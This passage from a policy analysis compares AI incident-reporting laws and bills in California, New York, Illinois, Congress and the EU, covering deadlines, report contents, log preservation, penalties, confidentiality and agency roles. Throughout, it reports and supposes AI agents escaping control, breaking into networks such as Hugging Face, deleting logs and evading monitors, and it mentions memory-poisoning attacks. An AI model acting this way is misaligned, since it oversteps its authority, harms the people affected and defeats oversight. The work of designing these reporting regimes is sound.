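| EU AI Act | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness | No separate deadline |

The European time limits depend on the harm that has already happened, while the American 24-hour rule applies when harm may be about to happen. The 24-hour notice also goes to different authorities from the ordinary report. In Illinois, for example, the notice goes to a law enforcement or public safety authority, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the ordinary report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

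"Discovery" is the least precise starting point for a reporting deadline. California's incident section doesn't specify whether a company discovers an incident when a monitoring system raises an alert, when an engineer reads the alert or when an investigation confirms the incident. A company that wants more time to report has a reason to choose the last of these.

The standard in New York, Illinois and FRONTIER is tighter because it is partly objective. The reporting period starts once the company has learned enough facts to conclude that an incident occurred, even if no one there has drawn that conclusion. Moran's wording is a little weaker because it depends on what the developer "knows, or reasonably believes". A company whose staff had seen alarming logs but hadn't made up their minds could argue that the period had not started.

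A stricter rule would start the count when the company should have known of the incident. American health privacy rules do this for data breaches, which count as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed them. None of the American texts in the table goes that far. Under them, a company with poor monitoring is better off than one with good monitoring, since a company that doesn't look won't learn the facts. But a should-have-known rule could make a report late before anyone at the company had heard of the incident, and officials would have to judge in hindsight what a careful company would have seen. This standard probably suits penalties better than deadlines. A regulator could start the 72 hours when a developer learns the facts, and separately punish a developer whose monitoring was so bad that it missed them.

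### One incident, several due dates

On March 1, 2027, an agent slips out of its developer's control and disrupts the computers at a clinic, and a patient is seriously hurt. The developer notices nothing until noon on March 10, when an automated monitor flags some odd network traffic and an engineer reads the alert. At noon on March 14 the company's investigators confirm what happened. Assume that both federal bills are in force and cover the developer. The due dates depend on whether the alert or the confirmation starts the count:

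| Rule | Due if the alert starts the count | Due if confirmation starts it |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour notice, if the danger continues | March 11 | March 15 |
| New York, Illinois and FRONTIER | March 13 | March 17 |
| Moran's bill | March 17 | March 21 |
| California and the June draft | March 25 | March 29 |
| EU, critical infrastructure | March 12 | March 16 |
| EU, death | March 20 | March 24 |
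| EU, other serious harm | March 25 | March 29 |

Because the patient survived, the 15-day European limit would apply unless the disruption at the clinic counted as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Whether the alert is enough for a "reasonable belief" depends on what it contained. If the monitor raises a hundred alerts a day and nearly all are false, one more probably isn't enough. But if this alert showed the agent's credentials in use on someone else's network, the 72 hours very likely began on March 10, and a company that waited for its investigators to finish would report at least a day late.

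The example also shows a drafting problem in FRONTIER. The 72-hour deadline runs from facts that support a reasonable belief, but the 24-hour deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident that poses an imminent risk. If the facts arrive on March 10 and discovery means confirmation on March 14, the ordinary report is due on March 13 and the urgent one on March 15. Gluck's summary of New York's law shows the same mismatch. A court might well read "discovers" more strictly to avoid this result, but it would be easier to start both deadlines at the same point.

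Under all of these rules, a June report would still have been on time if the monitor had first detected something in June, because none of the deadlines starts on March 1.

### What goes in the report

California requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York requires the same. FRONTIER requires much the same information and lets the Under Secretary add more by regulation.

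Moran's bill requires more detail. Besides a description, the developer must report any known or suspected attacker, method of attack, vulnerability or failed safeguard, and any implications for national security or public safety. It must also say when it discovered the information. California and FRONTIER require the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an official can't tell from the form whether the company met the deadline. FRONTIER's Under Secretary could fix this by adding a box for the discovery date.

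For agents, even Moran's list leaves out much of what an investigator would need. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They argue that it should describe the series of steps that led to the incident, because an agent's failure rarely comes down to one input and one output. That means recording the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, how much autonomy it had, and which other agents it exchanged messages with or delegated work to. They focus on attacks on agents, but suggest that the same description could serve for incidents that an agent causes.

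A record this detailed also creates risks. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Incidents are also hard to date to the hour, because agents often run across many machines whose clocks disagree. It makes sense to keep the first notice short and leave the full trajectory for a later report or for investigators to collect.

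The texts differ on whether a follow-up report is required. In California, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it can leave a vague first report unchanged. FRONTIER provides a way to amend reports "as necessary" but doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. Moran's bill requires companies to supplement their reports as material information becomes available, including information about the steps they are taking to reduce the risk. The EU's main reporting article lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

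### Keeping the evidence

An early report is much less useful if the logs are gone when somebody asks for them. Yet California's incident section, FRONTIER's reporting section and Moran's bill contain no express duty to preserve an agent's logs after an incident. Moran's bill would let the Secretary demand records, but the company may no longer have them. California and FRONTIER do require developers to keep, for five years, anything they redact from documents they publish. FRONTIER and Illinois also require them to keep audit reports for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

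EU law requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. If someone planted a false instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent acted on it in August, the January logs could lawfully have been deleted. The EU has also postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

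American drafters could copy one rule from the AI Act's main reporting article. A provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An engineer's first instinct is to patch the fault and restart the system, which can destroy the state that produced the fault. A good American version would let the company stop the agent immediately but require it to save a copy of the model, its memory and its logs beforehand or as soon as the danger has passed.

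### Penalties for late and missing reports

California allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue must still report, but it faces no fine under that provision if it doesn't. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois also allows up to $3 million for later violations. FRONTIER's maximum is $1 million and Moran's is $2 million, and both bills count each day as a separate violation. FRONTIER's penalty applies to all three tiers.

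A developer that files a report 30 days late could face penalties of up to $30 million under FRONTIER and $60 million under Moran's bill. In California, the limit is $1 million if the lapse counts as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that daily penalties like FRONTIER's, which were already in the June draft, may be less stringent than the state laws, because the states don't clearly cap the daily penalty for a continuing violation. That looks wrong for a single missing report, though it could be true for a company that breaks many rules at once.

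Daily penalties also give companies a stronger incentive than flat ones to file after the deadline has passed. A company that has missed a flat-penalty deadline gains nothing from filing and may keep quiet, whereas a daily penalty keeps growing until the company files. Moran's bill strengthens this incentive by requiring the Secretary to consider any good-faith effort to comply when setting the amount.

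All these sums are small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in under half an hour. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, the maximum would be $600 million. Even a modest fine may have some effect if it becomes public, because concealing an incident looks worse than reporting it.

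FRONTIER's ban on knowingly inaccurate statements covers transparency reports but not incident reports. This omission is odd but probably not serious, because general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency.

### Early and incomplete, or late and complete

The case for a long deadline is that first accounts are often wrong. In the first three days, the engineers who understand the incident are busy containing it, and they may not yet know whether the agent acted by itself or an outsider hijacked it. A hasty report can send officials after the wrong problem. Lawyers will also want to check every sentence, which takes up the engineers' time.

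But California's 15 days probably don't make reports much more accurate, because the form requires little that the company wouldn't know on the day of confirmation. Meanwhile, other developers may be running agents with the same flaw, and the logs may be disappearing. In the example above, the government could hear about the clinic as late as March 29, four weeks after the patient was hurt. That seems too long for systems that can do a person's day of work in an hour or two.

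A 72-hour deadline for a short first notice seems about right, and the 24-hour rule is reasonable when lives are at risk. Some of these notices will turn out to be false alarms. An agency could handle them if only a few companies had to report, and only a few serious kinds of event, but it might not be able to under the broadest categories in Moran's bill. The bill may allow seven days partly for this reason and partly because it asks for fuller reports. It also requires the Secretary to design the rules so that companies can report before they have all the facts, which Representative Moran's office emphasized when announcing the bill.

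The main weakness of California's law, FRONTIER and Moran's bill is that none sets a deadline for a second report explaining what went wrong. Moran's duty to supplement comes closest, but it applies only when new information becomes available, and a company that stops investigating will not find any. A fixed deadline for a fuller report, perhaps 30 days after the first notice with extensions for difficult cases, would let officials require a fast first notice and still get an explanation later.

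## How reports are protected, shared and used

The more a report explains, the riskier it is for the company that files it. Suppose the developer in the clinic example finds that its engineers had known for months about an open network route out of the test environment, and had put off the repair to meet a launch date. Every other developer should be told, so that it can check for the same fault. But the injured patient's lawyer could use the same information in court, where it would come close to proving negligence. A cautious company will therefore report only "a configuration issue, since resolved" unless the law gives it a reason to write more.

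### What the law can shield

Public-records laws are the most obvious way an incident report could become public. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a rival company, can request an agency's files. The act already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but officials, and sometimes a court, have to decide whether each passage qualifies. Congress can avoid those decisions by exempting incident reports as a class. That exemption would cover only the agency's files, so a plaintiff could still demand the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

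A reporting law needs a separate provision to protect legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege keeps a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court, but most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to one agency loses the privilege against everyone else too. Lawyers often direct the internal investigation after a serious incident, so the best account of what happened may be one the company can't share without losing the privilege. Similarly, a company that discloses a trade secret without safeguards can lose legal protection for it.

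A use restriction keeps the report out of lawsuits or regulatory proceedings but leaves the company liable for the incident. Immunity removes some of that liability, usually as a reward for reporting quickly. The Environmental Protection Agency has long offered partial immunity. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it and meets some other conditions can avoid the punitive part of a fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

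### Moran's restrictions, clause by clause

Representative Moran's bill combines a records exemption, a privilege clause and use restrictions, but offers no immunity. The details below come from the June text on the U.S. House website.

**Disclosure.** Reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws. The Secretary of Commerce must also set up procedures against "unauthorized disclosure" of sensitive material. The bill doesn't specify what the Secretary may publish.

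**Privilege.** Filing a report does not waive trade secret protection, attorney-client privilege or the protection for lawyers' working papers.

**Evidence.** Nobody may use the report, or material the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer. This clause probably wouldn't cover the agent's logs or an engineering review that the company also used to fix the fault. It protects only the developer, so a prosecutor could apparently use the report against an engineer it names. That gives the people who know most about the incident a reason to keep their names out of the report and to be less candid.

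**Regulation.** No federal, state or local government may use information a developer submits to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Under a strict reading, this could stop the Commerce Department from writing a better containment rule after five companies report the same failure.

**Exceptions.** Agencies may still use reports to respond to, mitigate or prevent risks to national security or public safety. This exception could undo much of the ban on using reports to regulate, since a regulator can describe most of its orders as preventing a risk to public safety. The Secretary may also use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, so a company that honestly states when it discovered an incident may prove that it filed late.

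The last exception preserves liability that someone can establish from information "obtained independently of the report", but the bill doesn't define independence. If an official reads about the open network route in the report and then subpoenas the logs that prove it, a court would have to decide whether the logs were obtained independently. In criminal cases where the government has compelled testimony under immunity, prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source, but Moran's bill doesn't assign that burden to anyone.

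**Sharing.** The Secretary may share reports with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the restrictions also apply to the agencies that receive them. The Secretary must also tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The restrictions would not bind those ten people, because the bill's definition of "agency" does not include Congress.

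California's SB 53 protects much less:

| Question | Moran's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public request a report? | No | No |
| Does filing waive privilege? | No | The law has no provision on this |
| Can a plaintiff use the report against the company? | No | The law has no bar on this |
| Can a regulator use it against the company? | Only to enforce the reporting duty or address a risk | The law has no bar on this |
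| Who else in government may receive it? | Federal agencies | State agencies, the legislature, the governor and the federal government |
| Must the government publish a summary? | No | Yes, once a year from 2027 |

SB 53 gives reports little protection, which partly explains why companies can tolerate a report form that requires so little detail. The required "short and plain statement" contains little that a plaintiff could use or that other developers could learn from.

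The two regimes could also undermine each other. Moran's restrictions apply only to information submitted under his bill, but a company might also have to report the same event to California, whose law has no such restrictions. A plaintiff could then ask for the California report, so lawyers would probably draft both reports with the weaker protection in mind.

### The White House changes its approach

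In October 2026 the White House threatened companies rather than reassuring them. The Super Intelligence Force called disclosure a national security obligation, although its statement included no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The following week, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

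A month later, at a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials seemed to take the opposite position. They advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report major incidents. They argued that agencies' standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site that relies on one official who asked for anonymity.

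The administration's own statement about the meeting was narrower. According to Reuters, as relayed in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the group discussed legal protection for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy firms, that report vulnerabilities and attacks. Reporting standards for AI developers were a separate topic. It is therefore unclear whether the task force ever decided to protect the developers whose models cause incidents.

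On December 7, a White House memo told regulatory agencies to review their policies immediately and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to propose ways to reduce the liability companies can face for reporting incidents, including those they have no legal duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*).

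The memo would help a frontier developer only a little. Federal agencies can promise not to impose their own penalties, but they can't stop the injured patient from suing or a state attorney general from investigating. The memo also concerns cybersecurity, and an agent's deletion of logs inside its developer's own network may not count as a cybersecurity incident. A report that California or New York requires may not count as voluntary.

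Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that reports an incident in 2027 needs protection that will still hold in 2031. A temporary enforcement policy may not provide that, but Congress could by writing the protection into a statute.

### How the aviation system works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA started a reporting program the next year, and in 1976 it arranged for reports to go to NASA, which pilots had less reason to fear.

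A pilot, controller or mechanic fills in a form describing what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and keep no record of who wrote the report. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others, publishes a monthly bulletin and puts many of the anonymized reports in a public database.

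The stamped strip is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from radar, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if:

- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence
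- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years

NASA does not protect reports of crimes or accidents. It passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

In recent years NASA has received around 100,000 reports a year. That total doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, because reporting is voluntary and the protection gives people a reason to file. But there are more than enough reports to show when the same confusing chart or runway sign keeps causing mistakes.

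Some of this would carry over to AI. An outside body could take reports from engineers, issue dated receipts and warn other developers within days. The exclusions also make sense, because the worst events belong in the mandatory system.

The bargain behind aviation reporting is harder to copy for AI. Pilots file reports because the FAA can take away their licenses and has promised not to if they report. AI engineers have no license and are more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Their companies mostly fear private lawsuits, state attorneys general and bad publicity, none of which a federal agency controls.

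Competition is less of an obstacle to sharing safety warnings than it seems. United and TWA were rivals, but a warning about a mountain contained no commercial secrets. A warning about a security flaw in a popular sandbox tool would be similar. A report on how a training method produced a deceptive model would be much harder to share, because the method may be the company's main advantage.

### Regulators and neutral recipients

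Wei and Heim suggest keeping learning and accountability in separate systems, partly because people who report incidents may fear a regulator's fines. But their aviation evidence also shows that a regulator can run voluntary reporting programs. The FAA has at least eight for aviation workers, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. In one of the best known, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report, and the FAA usually responds to an honest mistake with training or a warning.

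Reporting seems to depend on whether reporters believe the promise not to punish them. That promise is easier to believe when reports go to a neutral body that has no power to punish. A regulator can act on a report the same day, but people will trust it only after it has publicly held back from punishing reporters for years. No federal agency has had the chance to build that record with frontier AI.

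Several recipients of reports can also learn more than a single recipient could, if they combine their data. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%. For AI, a cloud provider or a hospital might supply information missing from a developer's report.

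CAISSI seems a natural choice as a neutral recipient because it is part of a standards institute that doesn't regulate. Its independence from political officials is less certain. The White House recently had CAISSI officials report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer might reasonably worry that what it admits to CAISSI would reach the people who decide on its government contracts. Congress could reduce that worry by forbidding the recipient to pass on company names except in an emergency, but then the regulator wouldn't know which company to inspect.

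### Does protection shield negligence?

One objection to use restrictions is that they help careless companies at the expense of the people those companies hurt. In the clinic example, the patient's lawyer could not use the one document in which the developer plainly admits what it knew. Companies might also route every embarrassing analysis through the reporting team and claim protection for it. And if companies expect fewer consequences, they may take less care, whereas researchers found that companies took more care when states made them report data breaches.

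Defenders reply that the restriction applies only to the report, not to the underlying facts. The patient's lawyer can still demand logs and emails and question engineers under oath. Moran's "sole purpose" test makes it hard to hide ordinary engineering work in a report. Defenders add that the patient loses little, because without protection a candid report might never be written.

This reply is stronger for voluntary reports than for compulsory ones. If the law already forces a company to report, the patient does lose a report that would have existed anyway, though it might have been vaguer. The reply also assumes that the other evidence survives. Moran's bill has no express duty to preserve an agent's logs, so the company could already have deleted the independent evidence the patient needs. Congress should not pass a use restriction without a preservation duty.

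One compromise would be to protect only the part of a report that analyzes causes. Courts could still see the basic notice, with the date, the type of event and the systems affected. Engineers could then write freely about why a safeguard failed, and the company could not use its report to hide the failure. American aviation law similarly keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of damages suits but lets courts see their factual findings.

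Immunity is harder to justify because it can remove liability even when the evidence is overwhelming. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends piloting safe harbors for candid, early reports, along with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. A pilot seems appropriate because there is little evidence so far that AI developers would disclose more if they had this protection. The safest version would reduce only government fines, leave victims' claims intact, and exclude any company that hid the incident or failed to fix its cause.

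### Employees who report

Employees provide a check on all these protections. If a company's report is vague, an engineer can supply the missing facts, and the engineer's own account would probably count as independent information under Moran's bill. But the bill doesn't protect that engineer from being fired.

California gives whistleblowers more protection. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

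However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who runs the test servers is not covered, even though they may be the first to notice an agent on the wrong network. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but most near misses break no law. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

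Such laws are a poor substitute for routine reporting. An engineer who would risk a career to report a catastrophe probably wouldn't do so to report a sandbox that leaked for ten minutes. The FAA's employee programs work because filing a report is an ordinary part of the job.

### Warning other companies

Moran's bill lets the Secretary share reports with agencies but doesn't require anyone to warn other developers. The same weakness kept United's warning from reaching other airlines. If three companies use the same sandbox software and an agent escapes from one of them, the other two need to know that day. The agency could send them the technical facts without naming the source. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes ensure lessons reach the whole industry.

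Companies can also warn each other directly, but their lawyers worry about antitrust law and liability. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 eases both worries for cyber threat information, but its status is precarious. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, reported that Congress had extended it only to December 11, while Stan wrote that its protections had already lapsed in January. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the December memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the act.

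Renewing the act would solve only part of the problem. The act probably covers information about a software flaw that let an agent escape, but probably not the reason the agent tried to escape, which may lie in its training. Congress would have to extend the protection to control incidents if it wanted developers to share information about them.

### What the public should see

From 2027, California must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation works well when there are hundreds of incidents, but under California's high threshold there may be one or two a year. With so few, a summary would either identify the company or contain almost nothing.

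Anonymity can also fail when someone else discloses what a report left out. In October, Anthropic published an account of several incidents without naming the systems its models had affected. According to Aydogan, Axios reported the same day that one of those systems was a State Department website, where a model had submitted visa applications.

Some details in a report, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak or the route an agent took out of a sandbox, could help others repeat the incident. Security researchers give vendors time, often 90 days, to fix a software flaw before publishing it. That approach suits a sandbox flaw better than a jailbreak, because one prompt may work on several companies' models and none of them may have a complete fix after 90 days. AI developers also train new models on text from the internet, so a public account of how one model evaded its monitors could end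 up in another model's training data.

These dangers justify withholding the prompt or the code, but rarely the whole incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. Constantin notes that companies often disclosed this year's breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

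A better rule would require the receiving agency to publish a short account of each serious incident by a fixed date, perhaps six months after the first notice. The account would cover what the system did, which safeguards failed and what the company changed. The agency could withhold technical details for longer, but it should have to give a reason and review the decision regularly.

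## State agencies and the dispute over federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois require reports of similar incidents, but to different kinds of agencies. Reports go to the disaster office in California, the financial regulator in New York, and both an emergency agency and a prosecutor in Illinois. Only California's law is in force so far, and Congress has not yet decided whether a federal law would leave any of them in place.

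### California's emergency office

In July 2025, the bill that became SB 53 still had the Attorney General running the system for reporting AI incidents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). By September, the bill gave that job to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Lawmakers further reduced the Attorney General's role by removing a power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. A later analysis from the same committee lists the loss of that power, but not the move to Cal OES, among the concessions made to the bill's opponents.

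SB 53 requires Cal OES to run the reporting channel, review what developers send, and restrict access to companies' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The incident section, as reproduced by CounselStack, does not give the office power to demand an agent's logs, question engineers, or order a repair. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

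The office has built an online portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES links to it from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The center coordinates the state's cyber defenses, and, according to the statute on CounselStack, its members include the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. That makes it a sensible home for the portal, since a warning from an AI company could reach federal investigators quickly. Cal OES has since hired Michael Chen, who worked with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53.

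The public doesn't yet know how many incident reports the portal has received, if any. The first official summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. It may contain very little. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that SB 53 also didn't cover the unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's models that came to light afterwards.

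At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. An empty summary in January would leave this unclear, because companies might have had no reportable incidents or might have hidden them. The quarterly risk summaries could be better evidence, because large developers must submit them whether or not anything goes wrong. A count of these submissions would show who is taking part, but the law doesn't require Cal OES to publish one.

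Cal OES can't change the definition of a "critical safety incident", which did not cover the July hack. It can write regulations only to accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers. Nobody has a standing duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and changing it requires a new law.

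California now looks likely to pass a new law. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger SB 53 after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended broader incident reporting, verified plans for containing models, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Cal OES advised on the recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

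If California widens its definition, Cal OES will have far more to analyze, and its record is worst on analysis after the event. It is required to complete a review after each declared emergency. A California Legislature analysis found 23 unfinished reviews, some dating back to 2017, and LAist found that the review of a 2021 oil spill in Orange County was still in progress. The office attributes the delays to the number and complexity of the disasters. Writing an anonymized summary of two or three AI incidents takes much less work than reviewing a wildfire, but investigating why an agent escaped might not.

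### New York's change of agency

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, instead send the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers.

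California's example explains the amended definitions but not the choice of DFS, since California had picked an emergency office. The amending bill's official caption, which LegiPlex reproduces, mentions an office to oversee developers' transparency and reporting but gives no reason for putting it in DFS.

The department's experience with incident reporting is the most likely reason. Since 2017, DFS has required the financial companies it regulates to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act allows. Jones Walker, another law firm, contrasts the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement with California. A DFS official who receives a vague notice from an AI developer will have colleagues with years of experience getting better notices from banks.

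The office also has stronger powers than Cal OES, including the power to adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. According to Davis Polk, the office enforces some duties of large developers and the Attorney General enforces others. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. Large developers then share the cost of administering these disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Banks already fund DFS in a similar way. The office can also use the statements to identify which large developers it should expect to hear from.

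Staffing the office will probably be harder than funding it. It needs people who can read an agent's logs and question the developer's explanation, and the companies it supervises pay such people far more than a state can. There are also very few large developers to share the cost of the office, and each has a reason to argue for a smaller one. The public may have to wait until 2028 to see how well the office copes, since that is when its first annual report is due according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the law.

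### Illinois and its two recipients

Under Illinois's SB 315, ordinary incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, which is close to the arrangement New York had dropped a few months earlier. KPMG (2026) describes the Illinois law as based on the other two, so the drafters presumably knew about both alternatives.

Developers in Illinois report to two recipients, so the prosecutor doesn't depend on another agency to forward a report. In California, Cal OES may forward reports to other agencies but doesn't have to. The Illinois approach gives developers a reason to be less candid, since they know a prosecutor will read their first notice. California developers have some of the same reason, though, because nothing in the state's law stops the Attorney General from using a report that Cal OES forwards.

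The Illinois emergency agency is better suited to the work than its name suggests, because it has run the state's nuclear safety program for more than twenty years, with its own technical staff and fees from reactor owners. None of its nuclear staff is an expert on AI agents, but the agency knows how to employ specialists who check on a dangerous industry between disasters, which most emergency offices have never had to do.

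### Emergency offices, prosecutors and financial regulators

An emergency office is well suited to handling the first hour after a report that an AI agent is loose in a hospital's network. It has people on duty at night, it knows whom to call, and companies have little reason to fear it. It is less suited to spending the next six months investigating why the agent got out and whether other models have the same fault.

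Prosecutors can compel evidence and go to court. Voters in all three states elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which gives the office some independence from a governor who wants to attract the AI industry. Prosecutors can also open an investigation without an incident report. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack even though SB 53 had not required a report, and he has since sued the company. But prosecutors work on one suspected violation at a time, and a case can take years. They rarely have reason to compare minor incidents in which nobody broke the law.

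California's Attorney General also receives whistleblower reports and, from 2027, must publish an anonymized summary of them. If an engineer reports a model's escape that the company never disclosed to Cal OES, only someone who reads both sets of reports will notice the omission. The law allows the two offices to share reports with other state agencies but doesn't require anyone to compare them.

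A financial regulator can write rules, and it gets to know the same few companies by supervising them continuously over many years. However, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) lacks leverage over AI developers. It can threaten a bank's license, but AI developers hold no license from it, and the penalties they face are tiny compared with their revenue.

New York's arrangement still looks the strongest of the three on paper, mainly because its office can fix a bad definition and knows which large companies it oversees, but the office has not yet handled any reports. California could get much of the same benefit by having Cal OES continue to receive reports and giving another body the power to write rules and ask follow-up questions.

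### The attempts to override the states

A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone, as Congress can by statute, so the order President Trump signed in December 2025 works indirectly. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be the most direct threat to state incident reporting, but it is doubtful that the commission, which Congress created to regulate communications, has the authority to adopt one.

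The order doesn't seem to have deterred the states much, though Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* had raised the possibility that it would lead them to reverse course. New York finished its amendments a little over three months after the order, and Illinois passed a new law within seven months. But KPMG warned in August that a challenge under the order was possible.

States would find a federal statute harder to resist. The FRONTIER bill, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, would have displaced the states' reporting rules and sent incident reports to a new office in the Commerce Department. Its definition of an incident was broader than California's, but states could not have required more than the bill did, however the technology changed.

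In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that after safety advocates objected, the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. This was awkward for Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 in 2025.

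In November Representative Lori Trahan revised FRONTIER so that it would preserve state laws stronger than the federal law. The other two bills that Hashim and colleagues counted as serious would do the same. The question for Congress has therefore moved from whether to replace the state duties to how a federal duty should fit with them.

### One national recipient

One argument for a single recipient is that reporting to several agencies could burden a company in the first three days of an incident. If all three state laws covered the developer whose agent disrupted a clinic, it would owe reports to Cal OES, DFS and two offices in Illinois, and to a federal agency if Congress added its own reporting duty. Each recipient could ask different questions while the same few engineers were trying to contain the agent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier bills in Michigan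 and Massachusetts, so the number of recipients could grow.

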